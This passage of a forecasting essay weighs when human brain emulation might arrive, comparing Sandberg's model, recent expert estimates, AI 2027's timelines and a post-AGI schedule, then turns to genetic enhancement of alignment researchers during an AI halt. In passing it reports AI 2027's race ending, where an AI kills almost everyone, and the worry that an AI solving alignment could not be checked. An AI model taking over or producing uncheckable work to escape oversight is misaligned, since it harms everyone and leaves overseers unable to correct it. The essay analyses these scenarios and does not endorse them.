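| S-curve, earlier data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| S-curve, revised data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

Removing the floor delays the median by half a century, because a plain exponential has to fit all the decades of data at once, including the slow ones, and so misses the speed-up after 2000. It still reaches every level of computing eventually, so Hanson's objection bears more on whether emulation ever arrives than on when. A forecaster who wants both no floor and fast growth can fit an exponential to recent years only, but Sandberg warned that choosing where those years begin can produce almost any rate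 of progress.

The switch between the two S-curves improved the odds of emulation, even though it moved the median date from 2059 to 2064. About 37% of all runs had succeeded by 2074 with the earlier data, compared with 40% by 2064 with the revised data. The median was probably earlier with the old data because the hard cases never succeeded and so were left out of the calculation.

### An estimate from 2026

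Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, recalls in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that he found the idea of uploading absurd in 2023. That year, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a single mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks a team could do it in about five. Expansion microscopy has improved, a method of colour-coding neurons makes them easier to tell apart, and a new AI tool cuts the human work of correcting traced neurons by a factor of about 80. But all three advances concern scanning, which was the last technology to be ready in only 8% of Sandberg's runs.

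Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would move human emulation to the late 2060s or even the late 2090s. His late-2040s date is earlier than three quarters of Sandberg's successful runs, but it is an optimistic estimate while Sandberg's 2064 is a median, and the two forecasts hardly disagree once the uncertainty is included.

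These forecasts may not be about the same thing, though. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals to fill the gaps. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success distinguishes a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as a human does, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of one particular person's memories and skills. Only the individual kind counts as uploading. Schons regards the transfer of a whole identity as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it, so "the late 2040s" is not a forecast of when anyone will be uploaded.

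He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule very much, because the work takes dozens of steps, many of which have to wait for the one before, and AI speeds up only some of them. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. People learn many of the skills from one another over years of lab work. Specialised microscopes are expensive, and human brain tissue raises ethical questions. A discovery could also make the job larger, for instance if a model of a neuron turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

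This argument shows that the laboratory work has a minimum duration, but not how long that is. Schons doesn't say how much of the wait until the late 2040s is chemistry and how much is people designing experiments, correcting software and looking for funding. AI could shorten the human part a great deal. His argument is a good reply to anyone who expects uploading to speed up as fast as software has, but it is weaker support for any particular decade.

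In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a large non-profit research centre in Seattle, announced that scientists now see human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and "likely a few decades away". A mainstream neuroscience institute would hardly have published this in 2008, so the idea has become respectable, but the article adds little evidence about the date. One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 survey, and the article quotes Schons and repeats his estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the fish. Sandberg has called the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and the field's forecasters mostly rely on one another's numbers.

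Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) includes a much earlier forecast. It summarizes a talk in which Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He proposed that a team could scan every synapse within a year for under $100 million, and that the kind of neural network behind language models could learn to interpret the scan. This forecast is very unlikely to come true, because as of late 2026 nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain.

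### What the AI data centres have changed

Hardware was the most common obstacle in Sandberg's model, but since 2014 AI companies have built computing capacity on a scale few people expected at the time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor. The world should have about 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if they ran nothing else. Schons estimates that an emulation using the simplest possible model of each neuron would need a similar number, 20,000 chips, so enough hardware already exists for emulation at that level of detail.

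Data centres have not removed the hardware obstacle at the roadmap's level 5. The memo's estimate starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 700 times fewer than the 10²² Sandberg and Bostrom allowed. They divided the brain into roughly one compartment per synapse, while the newer calculation uses five per neuron. An H100 can do about 67 trillion of the relevant operations per second, because the parts of the chip that speed up AI don't help with simulated neurons. At Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, simulating a human brain would take around 150 million of these chips, nearly four times the world's stock. Level 6 would take a thousand times more. The hardware obstacle is therefore gone only if the brain is on the simpler side of what the 2007 workshop expected.

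A project could run its emulation in slow motion. At a hundredth of natural speed, it would need 1.5 million chips instead of 150 million. But it would need just as much memory, because the state of every synapse still has to be stored. Sandberg left memory out of the model because he expected it to become cheap long before processing did. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations at mammalian scale. There was a hint of this in an appendix to the roadmap, which showed the speed of reading from memory improving tenfold only every 19 years.

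Scanning now depends mainly on scale and money. The memo estimates that a team could scan a human brain in one year with about 16,000 microscopes, of a type that still needs some development, and more than a thousand people to prepare the tissue. No such plant exists, but it would be about the size of one large factory. Sandberg set no budget for scanning, and Schons now expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, well above the model's billion-dollar ceiling. Somebody has to decide to pay for scanning, so it may come last more than 8% of the time.

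Limited knowledge of neuroscience is the obstacle that data centres have done least to remove. Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's models as severely short of data. Programmers can write the equations for a neuron, but they don't have the measurements to fill in the numbers. The worst gap is in the update rules. To learn how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would need to examine it in molecular detail at the beginning and end, but the methods that show that much detail destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways and dissecting them at set times. The memo leaves open whether a million such measurements would be enough or a hundred million would be needed. The larger number could cost more than scanning the brain.

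The run worked by hand earlier gives a rough idea of how this changes the date. In that run, an industrial effort started in 2029 and finished the neuroscience 22 years later, in 2051, but the hardware wasn't ready until 2058. If the computers are ready now, the run ends when the neuroscience does. But the average start is now 2035, so the neuroscience ends in 2057. The data centres therefore bring this imaginary project forward by one year, and starting the work in 2027 would bring it forward by another eight, to 2049.

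## AI comes first and makes uploading possible soon afterwards

In Schons's schedule, human researchers do the work, with AI as one of their tools. Many AI forecasters expect AGI well before the 2040s, and it could do the researchers' jobs itself, running as a very large number of copies at many times human speed. If they are right, the date of uploading depends on when AGI arrives and how long it then takes to develop uploading. Estimates of that development time range from a few months to more than ten years.

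### The dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this forecast, told as a month-by-month story. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research until, around the end of 2027, its systems surpass people at everything. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, copies of the leading system think at about 200 times human speed, so each does about a century of thinking in the first half of 2028. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to build a safer system and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

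The scenario's website also has a graphic that sorts technologies into science fiction, emerging and existing. According to a mailing-list post, *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025), the graphic shows uploading as an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the same graphic has mind uploading available by 2029. Only Clark's post gives the exact months, though Buterin's description is consistent with them. Neither writer gives a calculation behind the dates. Clark defends them by saying that such things happen when change is exponential, and expects any error to be many months but not many years.

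*AI 2027* sets out a timetable that its authors did not think was more likely than not. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI at publication and that their medians were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. A forecast with a long tail of late dates often has a median well after its most likely year, so the scenario's October 2028 date for uploading is not the authors' even-odds date.

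Their newer forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the scenario, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027, nineteen months before uploading exists. The same gap after mid-2028 would put uploading at the beginning of 2030.

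Measurements of AI's research ability give this timetable some support. In July 2025, Buterin cited a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete alone doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI could complete the equivalent of a whole human career's work alone in the mid-2030s. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR on 20 November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. A career is around 80,000 working hours, which is eleven and a half doublings beyond 27 hours, so AI would reach it in 2030 if that pace held.

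METR's tasks are mostly software, however, and a model can test a program thousands of times in the time it takes to stain one slice of brain. The trend is good evidence that AI will soon do most AI research, but it doesn't show how fast AI could then do neuroscience.

### A century of biology in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (which shares its title with the later account of Kurzweil's ideas), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue for a similar rate of progress across technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their main reason is that the supply of AI research labour can grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever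 has.

People who quote Amodei in support of early uploading tend to leave out his own forecast for it. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it outside the 5-to-10-year window even with powerful AI. Yet he expects AI to speed up progress about tenfold, which would cut the 38 years until Sandberg's median date of 2064 to less than four. He must think either that uploading is more than half a century away at the ordinary pace, or that laws and public opinion would delay it.

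Why tenfold, if AI can think 200 times faster than people? Suppose a research programme would take N years at today's pace, a share w of that time is unavoidable waiting for cells, chemicals or machines, and AI does everything else s times faster. The programme then takes

N × (w + (1 − w)/s) years.

With N = 100, s = 200 and no waiting, the programme takes half a year, as in *AI 2027*. If 5% of the original time is waiting, it takes about five and a half years. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than half a year, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting. To cut a 38-year programme to one year, waiting must make up less than about 2.6% of the original time.

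Kokotajlo and colleagues include real-world delays in their scenario. New medicines move through the US drug regulator at "excruciatingly slow" speed, and the superintelligence starts with only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. In response, AI systems expand physical production by directing human workers through phones and smart glasses and converting existing factories. By the end of 2028, they produce a million new robots a month.

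Better organisation would also help. Schons complains that work on emulation is scattered among separate academic laboratories, a problem an AI-run project would not have. Independent experiments could also run side by side, which removes much of the waiting in an ordinary research programme. The remaining time would depend on the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Somebody has tried to work out how long that chain is for uploading.

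### The schedule after AGI

The LessWrong memo whose chip counts appeared in the last section also contains the most detailed schedule, which starts on the day AGI arrives. Its author posts as djbinder, whose career history matches the one on Damon Binder's AI Frontiers page: a physics doctorate, then Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Binder expects AGI within 5 to 10 years and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then.

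| Step | Months | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 | Grow neurons, stimulate them, take them apart, then test the rules on a fresh batch |
| Validate on mice | 2–4 | Scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation, compare it with living mice |
| Scan a human | 2–4 | Prepare, image and reconstruct about 1.2 million blocks of tissue |

The low estimates for the steps add up to seven months and the high estimates to twenty. Binder's best case is about six months, which requires that the steps overlap a little, molecular simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. He thinks more than a year is more realistic.

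The length of the first step depends on how fast neurons grow. Laboratories can turn stem cells into neurons, but the cells need one to three months before their synapses work well enough to study. Growing one batch to find the rules and another to check them takes three to six months. If simulations prove a poor substitute for experiments, the project needs three or four batches in sequence, and the step takes six to twelve months.

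The mouse comes next because scanning destroys the brain. If a team scans a person and then finds it failed to record some important molecule, it can't scan that brain again. A mouse brain takes only weeks to scan, so the team can correct the same mistake by scanning another mouse. Each correction still adds weeks or months, and a cautious team might want to succeed with a monkey before trying a human.

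Two to four months is enough to check whether an emulated mouse runs, eats and learns a maze like a real one, but not whether it still remembers the maze a year later, because comparing it with a living mouse would take a year. A project that kept to Binder's schedule would upload people based on tests that covered a few months at most.

The order of the steps in this estimate is more trustworthy than the numbers, because it follows from what each step needs. Binder wrote the memo with help from Anthropic's Claude, and most of the costs and quantities come from appendices that are mostly Claude's rough calculations. Anyone who wants a shorter schedule has to say which step to drop or speed up.

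On these figures, the dates in *AI 2027* are very optimistic but not absurd. October 2028 is six months after superintelligence in the slowdown ending and about ten months after it in the race ending. Binder's more realistic figure would move uploading to 2029. The forecasts of uploading in 2028 and of uploading a year or more after AGI therefore differ mainly in their dates for AGI.

### What intelligence can speed up

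The biggest saving is in tracing neurons. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. If AI could trace the neurons accurately on its own, the computing might cost as little as a few million dollars.

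AI could also choose better experiments. Neuroscientists used around a hundred recordings to work out the classic timing rule for one kind of synapse, which relates the synapse's change in strength to the order in which two neurons fire. Models of single chemical pathways have taken thousands. Nobody has yet learned the full update rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types. The memo's low figure of a million measurements would allow at least a thousand for each type, which might be enough if researchers can study the types separately. The high figure is more likely if the rules for one type depend on which other types surround it. An AI that picked the most informative measurements might keep the number nearer the low end.

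A superintelligence would have more room to improve simulation than experiment, because a better algorithm makes every simulated measurement cheaper, while a dish of neurons costs about the same whoever runs the experiment. A recent simulation of one chemical process in a single synaptic spine, the tiny knob on which a synapse sits, needed about ten days on one node of a supercomputer to cover ten seconds of biological time. Per measurement, simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as experiment, although each run records every molecule throughout, whereas an experiment shows only the final state. A superintelligence might find that most of the molecules don't need to be tracked, which would make simulation much more competitive with experiment.

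Growing the neurons is harder to speed up. Binder treats the months they take to mature as a fixed limit, which may be slightly too strict, because surgeons already remove small pieces of mature, living brain during operations for epilepsy and tumours, and laboratories keep them alive for experiments. But there is far too little of this tissue for a million measurements.

Tissue chemistry is slow for a similar reason. Each cubic-millimetre block takes four or five days to process, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. A better chemist might find faster reagents, but molecules would still have to diffuse through the block. Processing many blocks at once shortens the total, but Binder still expects a whole brain to take at least several weeks to prepare.

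Getting enough microscopes is a manufacturing problem. The world now makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. A one-year scan needs 16,000, a four-month scan needs 48,000, and a two-month scan needs 96,000. At $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, parts for the two faster scans would cost between $2.4 billion and $9.6 billion.

Binder thinks factories could build the microscopes while the neuroscience is still going on, which is plausible because the microscopes are fairly simple. In a separate article from August 2026, listed by AI Frontiers, he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, building 100,000 microscopes would be trivial within a decade, but a project that had to finish within a year or so of AGI would get only one or two doublings. Its microscopes would have to come mostly from factories that exist when AGI arrives.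 The project would also have to order them before the mouse research had shown what they needed to detect.

That last problem could badly delay the schedule. Current staining shows four to six kinds of molecule in one round of imaging, and up to about twenty over several rounds. If a model needs 200, at the low end of what Schons fears, staining five per round would take 40 rounds. A human scan planned for three months would then take ten years, or need forty times as many microscopes to finish on time. Superintelligence may matter most here, because it could work out which molecules are redundant.

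### Could a superintelligence find another way to scan?

Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to assume that AI could make uploading possible soon after it arrives. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. At 16,000 microscope-years per brain, scanning eight billion brains would take about 130 trillion microscope-years. Either the robots preserve the brains and scan them over a very long time, or the AI has invented a far better way to scan them.

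Binder is sceptical that a far better way to image the brain exists. The smallest features that matter are about 15 nanometres across and are spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Functional MRI, the standard way to image activity in a living brain, resolves about 100 micrometres, which is nearly 7,000 times too coarse in each direction. The best light microscopes for living tissue resolve about one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light.

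Researchers are developing two other methods. One uses X-rays to image fixed tissue in three dimensions without slicing it, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. So far it works only on samples tens of micrometres wide, using beams from a particle accelerator. At present speeds, imaging a human brain would take millions of years. The other method uses viruses to give each neuron in a living brain a unique genetic barcode. Researchers then dissect the brain and read the connections with a DNA sequencer. This method has never mapped all the synapses in any brain, and it loses much of the spatial and molecular detail that an image records.

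Binder also suggests that the amount of information may set a limit. Describing each of 170 trillion synapses in about 100 bits takes two petabytes, and he knows of no channel that could carry so much out of living tissue without damaging it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because two petabytes spread over a year is about 540 million bits per second, the speed of a good home broadband connection. A very large number of tiny sensors inside the brain could send that much, if anyone could build them and place one near every synapse, though the synapses would keep changing during the year. The main obstacle is therefore placing the sensors, which would take something like Kurzweil's robots in the capillaries. Binder admits that he hasn't looked hard at such ideas.

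Even if scanning a human took no time, Binder's total would fall only from 7–20 months to 5–16, since the neurons would still have to grow and the mouse would still have to pass its tests. A scanner that left the brain alive would affect the number of volunteers much more than the timing, because people who would never agree to destructive scanning might accept a procedure they could survive.

### Uploads in a world that already has AGI

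If AGI comes first, emulations will probably matter little to the economy. Evolution shaped the brain under tight limits on energy and materials, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit that inefficiency, while an AI designed for a job could leave it out. Binder also calculates that a detailed emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed on current hardware, because its chips must synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain time. Moravec had imagined uploads that thought a thousand times faster than humans. Given the inefficiency, the speed limit and the running costs, an employer would have little reason to hire an upload unless the job specifically required a human.

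Some safety researchers have hoped that uploaded copies of trusted people could supervise the first superintelligent machines. On Binder's schedule, the copies would arrive after those machines, unless governments halt AI in the meantime. He does not think work done now would change that schedule much. He guesses that everything the field achieves before AGI would shorten the wait between AGI and uploading by two weeks if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is twenty years away. In Sandberg's model, by contrast, starting the neuroscience eight years earlier could bring uploading eight years closer.

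None of this affects the value of uploading to someone who is dying or who wants to live as software. That person would care more about the quality of the copy than its productivity, and rushing could reduce that quality. Antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, and sedatives such as Valium interfere with forming memories. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be like the original person on a strong drug that never wears off, recognisable but with different moods and a different way of learning. In the worst case, it might be deranged. Anyone who could safely wait would have good reason to let others upload first.

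How many people could be uploaded would depend on who controlled the AI. Buterin points out a tension in the scenario, because if uploading is available by 2029, people could keep backups of themselves in robot bodies, even on Mars, and a plague in 2030 could not kill them all. His argument assumes that the technology spreads beyond whoever owns the leading AI. In the race ending it doesn't spread, and the stored scans are not uploads until somebody runs them.

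In the slowdown ending, people survive. Kokotajlo and colleagues list questions that need a collective decision, including whether people may upload themselves and make any number of copies. By then, a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials controls the superintelligence.

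## Genetically enhanced people come first, if AI is held back

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company's caution delays superintelligence by only a few months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to stop frontier AI for decades. He hopes people much smarter than today's researchers will use the time to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety before turning to genetics, has written in detail about where those people could come from. If the biology works and governments hold AI back, the first strongly enhanced people will be children conceived through IVF.

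### The case for smarter people first

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, that alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend) is solvable but too hard for people of present ability. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they could make gold and were always wrong, and they think AI researchers are no better at telling a real solution from an attractive idea. In most sciences, researchers eventually correct such mistakes through failed experiments, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

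They want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who would notice when they were rationalising and expect a plan to work only when it would. They don't want to give the job to an AI, because an AI clever enough to do it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would at least keep ordinary human emotions and motives.

It isn't obvious that intelligence brings this kind of self-knowledge. Einstein, for example, spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain, though they think it is the most promising of several that deserve funding. They also say it can't run alongside an AI race, because even researchers well beyond Einstein's level would need years or decades.

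Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations above the mean rests on a similar judgement. Some of the problems in alignment are philosophical, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone now alive could solve them in the few decades available. The exact number is a guess, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't aim higher because each further change to how a human brain develops adds risk.

Smarter people might also make the danger worse. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, answers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test. Under this test, anyone who thinks more intelligence would raise the risk should say whether less would lower it. If it wouldn't, the present level must be the safest one, which would be a strange coincidence. But one can reasonably argue that less intelligence would lower the risk, since less intelligent people might never have learned to make the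 chips.

A better argument in the same essay is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than simply cutting someone open. People trying to build a powerful AI can also fail many times and learn from each failure, while people trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt. Greater intelligence should therefore help the people working on safety more.

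But many very intelligent people already work at AI companies, and some enhanced people would join them. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but expects sufficiently smart researchers to recognise the danger, and the others to become discouraged if nearly everyone who is obviously smarter tells them to stop. His expectation depends on the danger being as obvious as he believes. If the risk is more like 10%, brilliant people could keep disagreeing about whether to take it.

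### Why not upload the researchers?

Uploading would produce smarter researchers without waiting for children to grow up. An emulated brain could also grow as far as the hardware allowed, whereas the skull limits the size of an enhanced biological brain. Benson-Tilsen still prefers germline methods, partly because a half-successful emulation could itself be a major advance towards AGI.

The other worry is that an emulation's values might drift. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that the structures beneath the cortex, which strongly shape what a person wants, are more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to model. Engineers would fill many gaps by trial and error until the model behaved well. A genetically enhanced child would still get their values from a human brain and a human upbringing.

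### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these genetic methods that parents can use today. The size of the gain depends on how much embryos from the same couple differ. Each embryo gets a random half of each parent's genome, and about half of the genetic variance in a population lies between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

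15 × √(R²/2).

For a score that explains 12%, this is 15 × √0.06, or about 3.7 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos should gain about 5.7 points over that couple's average embryo. The best of five gains 4.3 points and the best of a hundred gains 9.2, so going from ten embryos to a hundred less than doubles the gain.

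Real gains are smaller, first because a polygenic score partly reflects the home a child grows up in as well as the child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to success at school also tend to provide more money and more books. All their children share that advantage, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Saskia Selzam and colleagues measured this effect in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019), using more than 2,000 pairs of non-identical British twins. For cognitive traits, the scores predicted differences between families about 60% more strongly than differences between twins. Reducing the gain accordingly would leave roughly 4 of the 5.7 points.

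Many embryos also fail to become babies. If half of a couple's ten embryos would fail after transfer, the couple is in effect choosing the best of about five, and the expected gain falls to around 3 points. Few couples start with ten good embryos, because egg retrieval works less well after a woman's mid-thirties. The scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European volunteers in the original studies.

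Companies have started selling the service anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that two American start-ups, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering IQ predictions for embryos. The geneticist Shai Carmi told the paper to expect an average gain of three or four points. In 2024, the Guardian had reported that managers at Heliospect Genomics promised an undercover customer a gain of more than six points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Six points is close to what the formula gives before any deductions. A better score, one that explained 20% of the variance, would raise the gain to 7.3 points. But the same deductions apply unless a company has tested its score on siblings.

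A gain of three points is real but far too small for Benson-Tilsen's purpose. It would not make anyone as capable as von Neumann, and parents would not notice it in their child.

### From three points to fifty

Embryo selection is inefficient because even the best embryo carries many chromosomes for which a parent had a better copy. Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the better copy of each chromosome from each parent. Each parent has two copies of 22 non-sex chromosomes, so a child would inherit all 44 better copies by chance only about once in 18 trillion births. If a laboratory could select the better copy every time, and the relevant variants are spread evenly across the chromosomes, the child's genetic score would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the couple's average. With a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, this predicts a gain of about 19 IQ points.

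Iterated meiotic selection goes further by breeding cells instead of people. Meiosis is the division that makes eggs and sperm, in which a cell shuffles its two sets of chromosomes and passes on one set. Technicians would induce meiosis in the laboratory, read the DNA of many resulting cells, fuse two of the best into a new cell with a full genome, and repeat. If each of the two were the best of 100, the first round would raise the score by about 2.5 standard deviations. Reaching the 10 standard deviations on which Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 50 points is based would take more than four rounds, because each round leaves less variation to select from and so the next raises the score less.

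Benson-Tilsen thinks the whole process could take a few months once biologists can induce meiosis in human cells that then keep growing, which nobody can do yet. The cells need to keep growing because reading a cell's DNA destroys the cell, so technicians have to test one copy and keep another.

Germline editing changes variants directly, so it can introduce ones that neither parent has, but it has to target exactly the right ones. A polygenic score often includes a marker that has no effect itself but sits near a variant that does. Selection still works with such a marker because the two are inherited together, but editing the marker alone does nothing. Each known variant also shifts IQ by only a fraction of a point, so a gain of 50 points would take hundreds of edits.

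All three methods produce a cell with the desired genome, but that cell still has to become a healthy child. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes an embryo uses, and for some genes only the father's or the mother's copy should be active. Cells grown in a dish usually have the wrong marks. Benson-Tilsen considers correcting them the main bottleneck for the whole programme.

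Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells. In 2024, Murase and colleagues at Kyoto University reproduced in human cells much of the natural process that erases the old marks, though the cells did not become working eggs or sperm. A laboratory might also avoid the problem by taking chromosomes from natural sperm or eggs, which already carry the correct marks. This favours chromosome selection, although that method is expected to produce a smaller gain than many rounds of breeding.

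### Would fifty points be fifty points?

If an easy change to the genome made people smarter without any drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and suggests several ways around it. A brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce but hardly matters now. Laboratory selection can also be much stronger than natural selection, which constantly has to remove new harmful mutations.

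The genetic effects might also stop adding up. A critic commenting under one of Benson-Tilsen's essays objects that genetic results can't be assumed to hold far outside the range they were measured in, unlike the physics that engineers relied on to send a rocket to the moon. Animal breeding suggests that Benson-Tilsen and the critic are both partly right. Chickens raised for meat now grow to about four times the size of 1950s birds of the same age, far outside the old range, so the genetic effects did keep adding up. But the birds' legs and hearts have suffered. Nobody would accept similar harm in a child, and some side effects in a human brain might not show for decades.

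Even a gain of 50 points is only 3.3 standard deviations, well short of 7. An enhanced child would need the other 3.7 from ordinary luck, which happens about once in 9,000 births, so a million enhanced children would include roughly 110 who reached the target. If their parents were bright enough to give them an average head start of one standard deviation, the odds would improve to about one in 290.

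The plan therefore needs a large number of enhanced children, not a small secret project. Benson-Tilsen also wants many children because wisdom, curiosity and good judgement are harder to select for than IQ, so people who combine them with great intelligence would have to turn up by chance. Much depends on whether ordinary parents can get the treatment, and at first they may not be able to.

### Why not enhance adults?

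An adult treatment would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Yudkowsky has said he doubts there would be time for genetically engineered people. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 250,000 people in the world are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 3 standard deviations, the most that Benson-Tilsen expects from adult gene editing, would take all of them to the target.

But no treatment comes close to that ceiling. Doctors would have to get the editing molecules past the barrier that protects the brain from most drugs and into billions of neurons, and current editors damage some of the DNA they touch. The best-known proposal was an online essay called *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing*. kman, who co-wrote it with one other person, called it "very overly optimistic" in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and said the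 proposal could not work without big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. kman still wants a huge project to attempt those breakthroughs, but thinks germline engineering is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades.

Benson-Tilsen argues in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that methods for enhancing adults might not be faster than reprogenetics. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the billions of people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. A researcher who tries one may wait a year for results from a single volunteer, whose test scores might have risen only through practice. Researchers can use animals to test whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes a person better at philosophy. If many such trials have to run one after another, the search could take decades.

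A developing brain can also compensate for many genetic changes. An adult brain has already pruned many of its long-range connections and stabilised others, so it is less able to adjust.

Benson-Tilsen would probably leave germline work to join an effort to enhance adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because it could run many trials at once. Adult enhancement may therefore come second mainly because nobody has funded it on that scale. A government frightened enough to halt AI might be willing to do so.

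### Laws and laboratories

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, embryo selection is legal, but a clause that Congress has attached to budget laws since 2015 prevents the drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

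In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. But later that year, a start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million from investors for research into whether embryo editing can be made safe. The company says it aims to prevent disease.

The safety problem is serious even for a single edit. When Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) cut one gene in human embryos, about half the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryos then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors do less damage because they don't cut both strands of the DNA. But if each edit had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, only about one cell in twenty would come through 300 edits without serious harm. A laboratory could grow many cells and keep the undamaged ones, which is another reason enhancement on this scale depends on growing embryos from cultured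 cells.

Benson-Tilsen expects the laws to relax as the methods prove safe, because the same tools would protect children from disease, and many more parents want healthy children than want geniuses. That seems plausible for preventing disease, but it is less clear that countries with painful memories of eugenics would also allow the methods to be used to raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenicists wanted the state or an elite to decide which traits were good, whereas parents would choose for their own children. Critics answer that earlier supporters of "liberal" eugenics had good motives too.

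### Will a halt last long enough?

Before there can be enhanced researchers, the method must be developed and the first children must grow up. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up. A commenter under *New cause area*, a post that asks donors to support this work, allows 20 to 25 because researchers also need training. If laboratories solved the remaining problems in five years and the first children were ready at 20, their careers would begin around 2051. If development took a couple of decades, as kman suggests, their careers would begin in the late 2060s.

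AI has to stay halted throughout. Suppose that a halt has the same chance h of collapsing in every year that it lasts. The probability that it survives for T years is then

e^(−hT).

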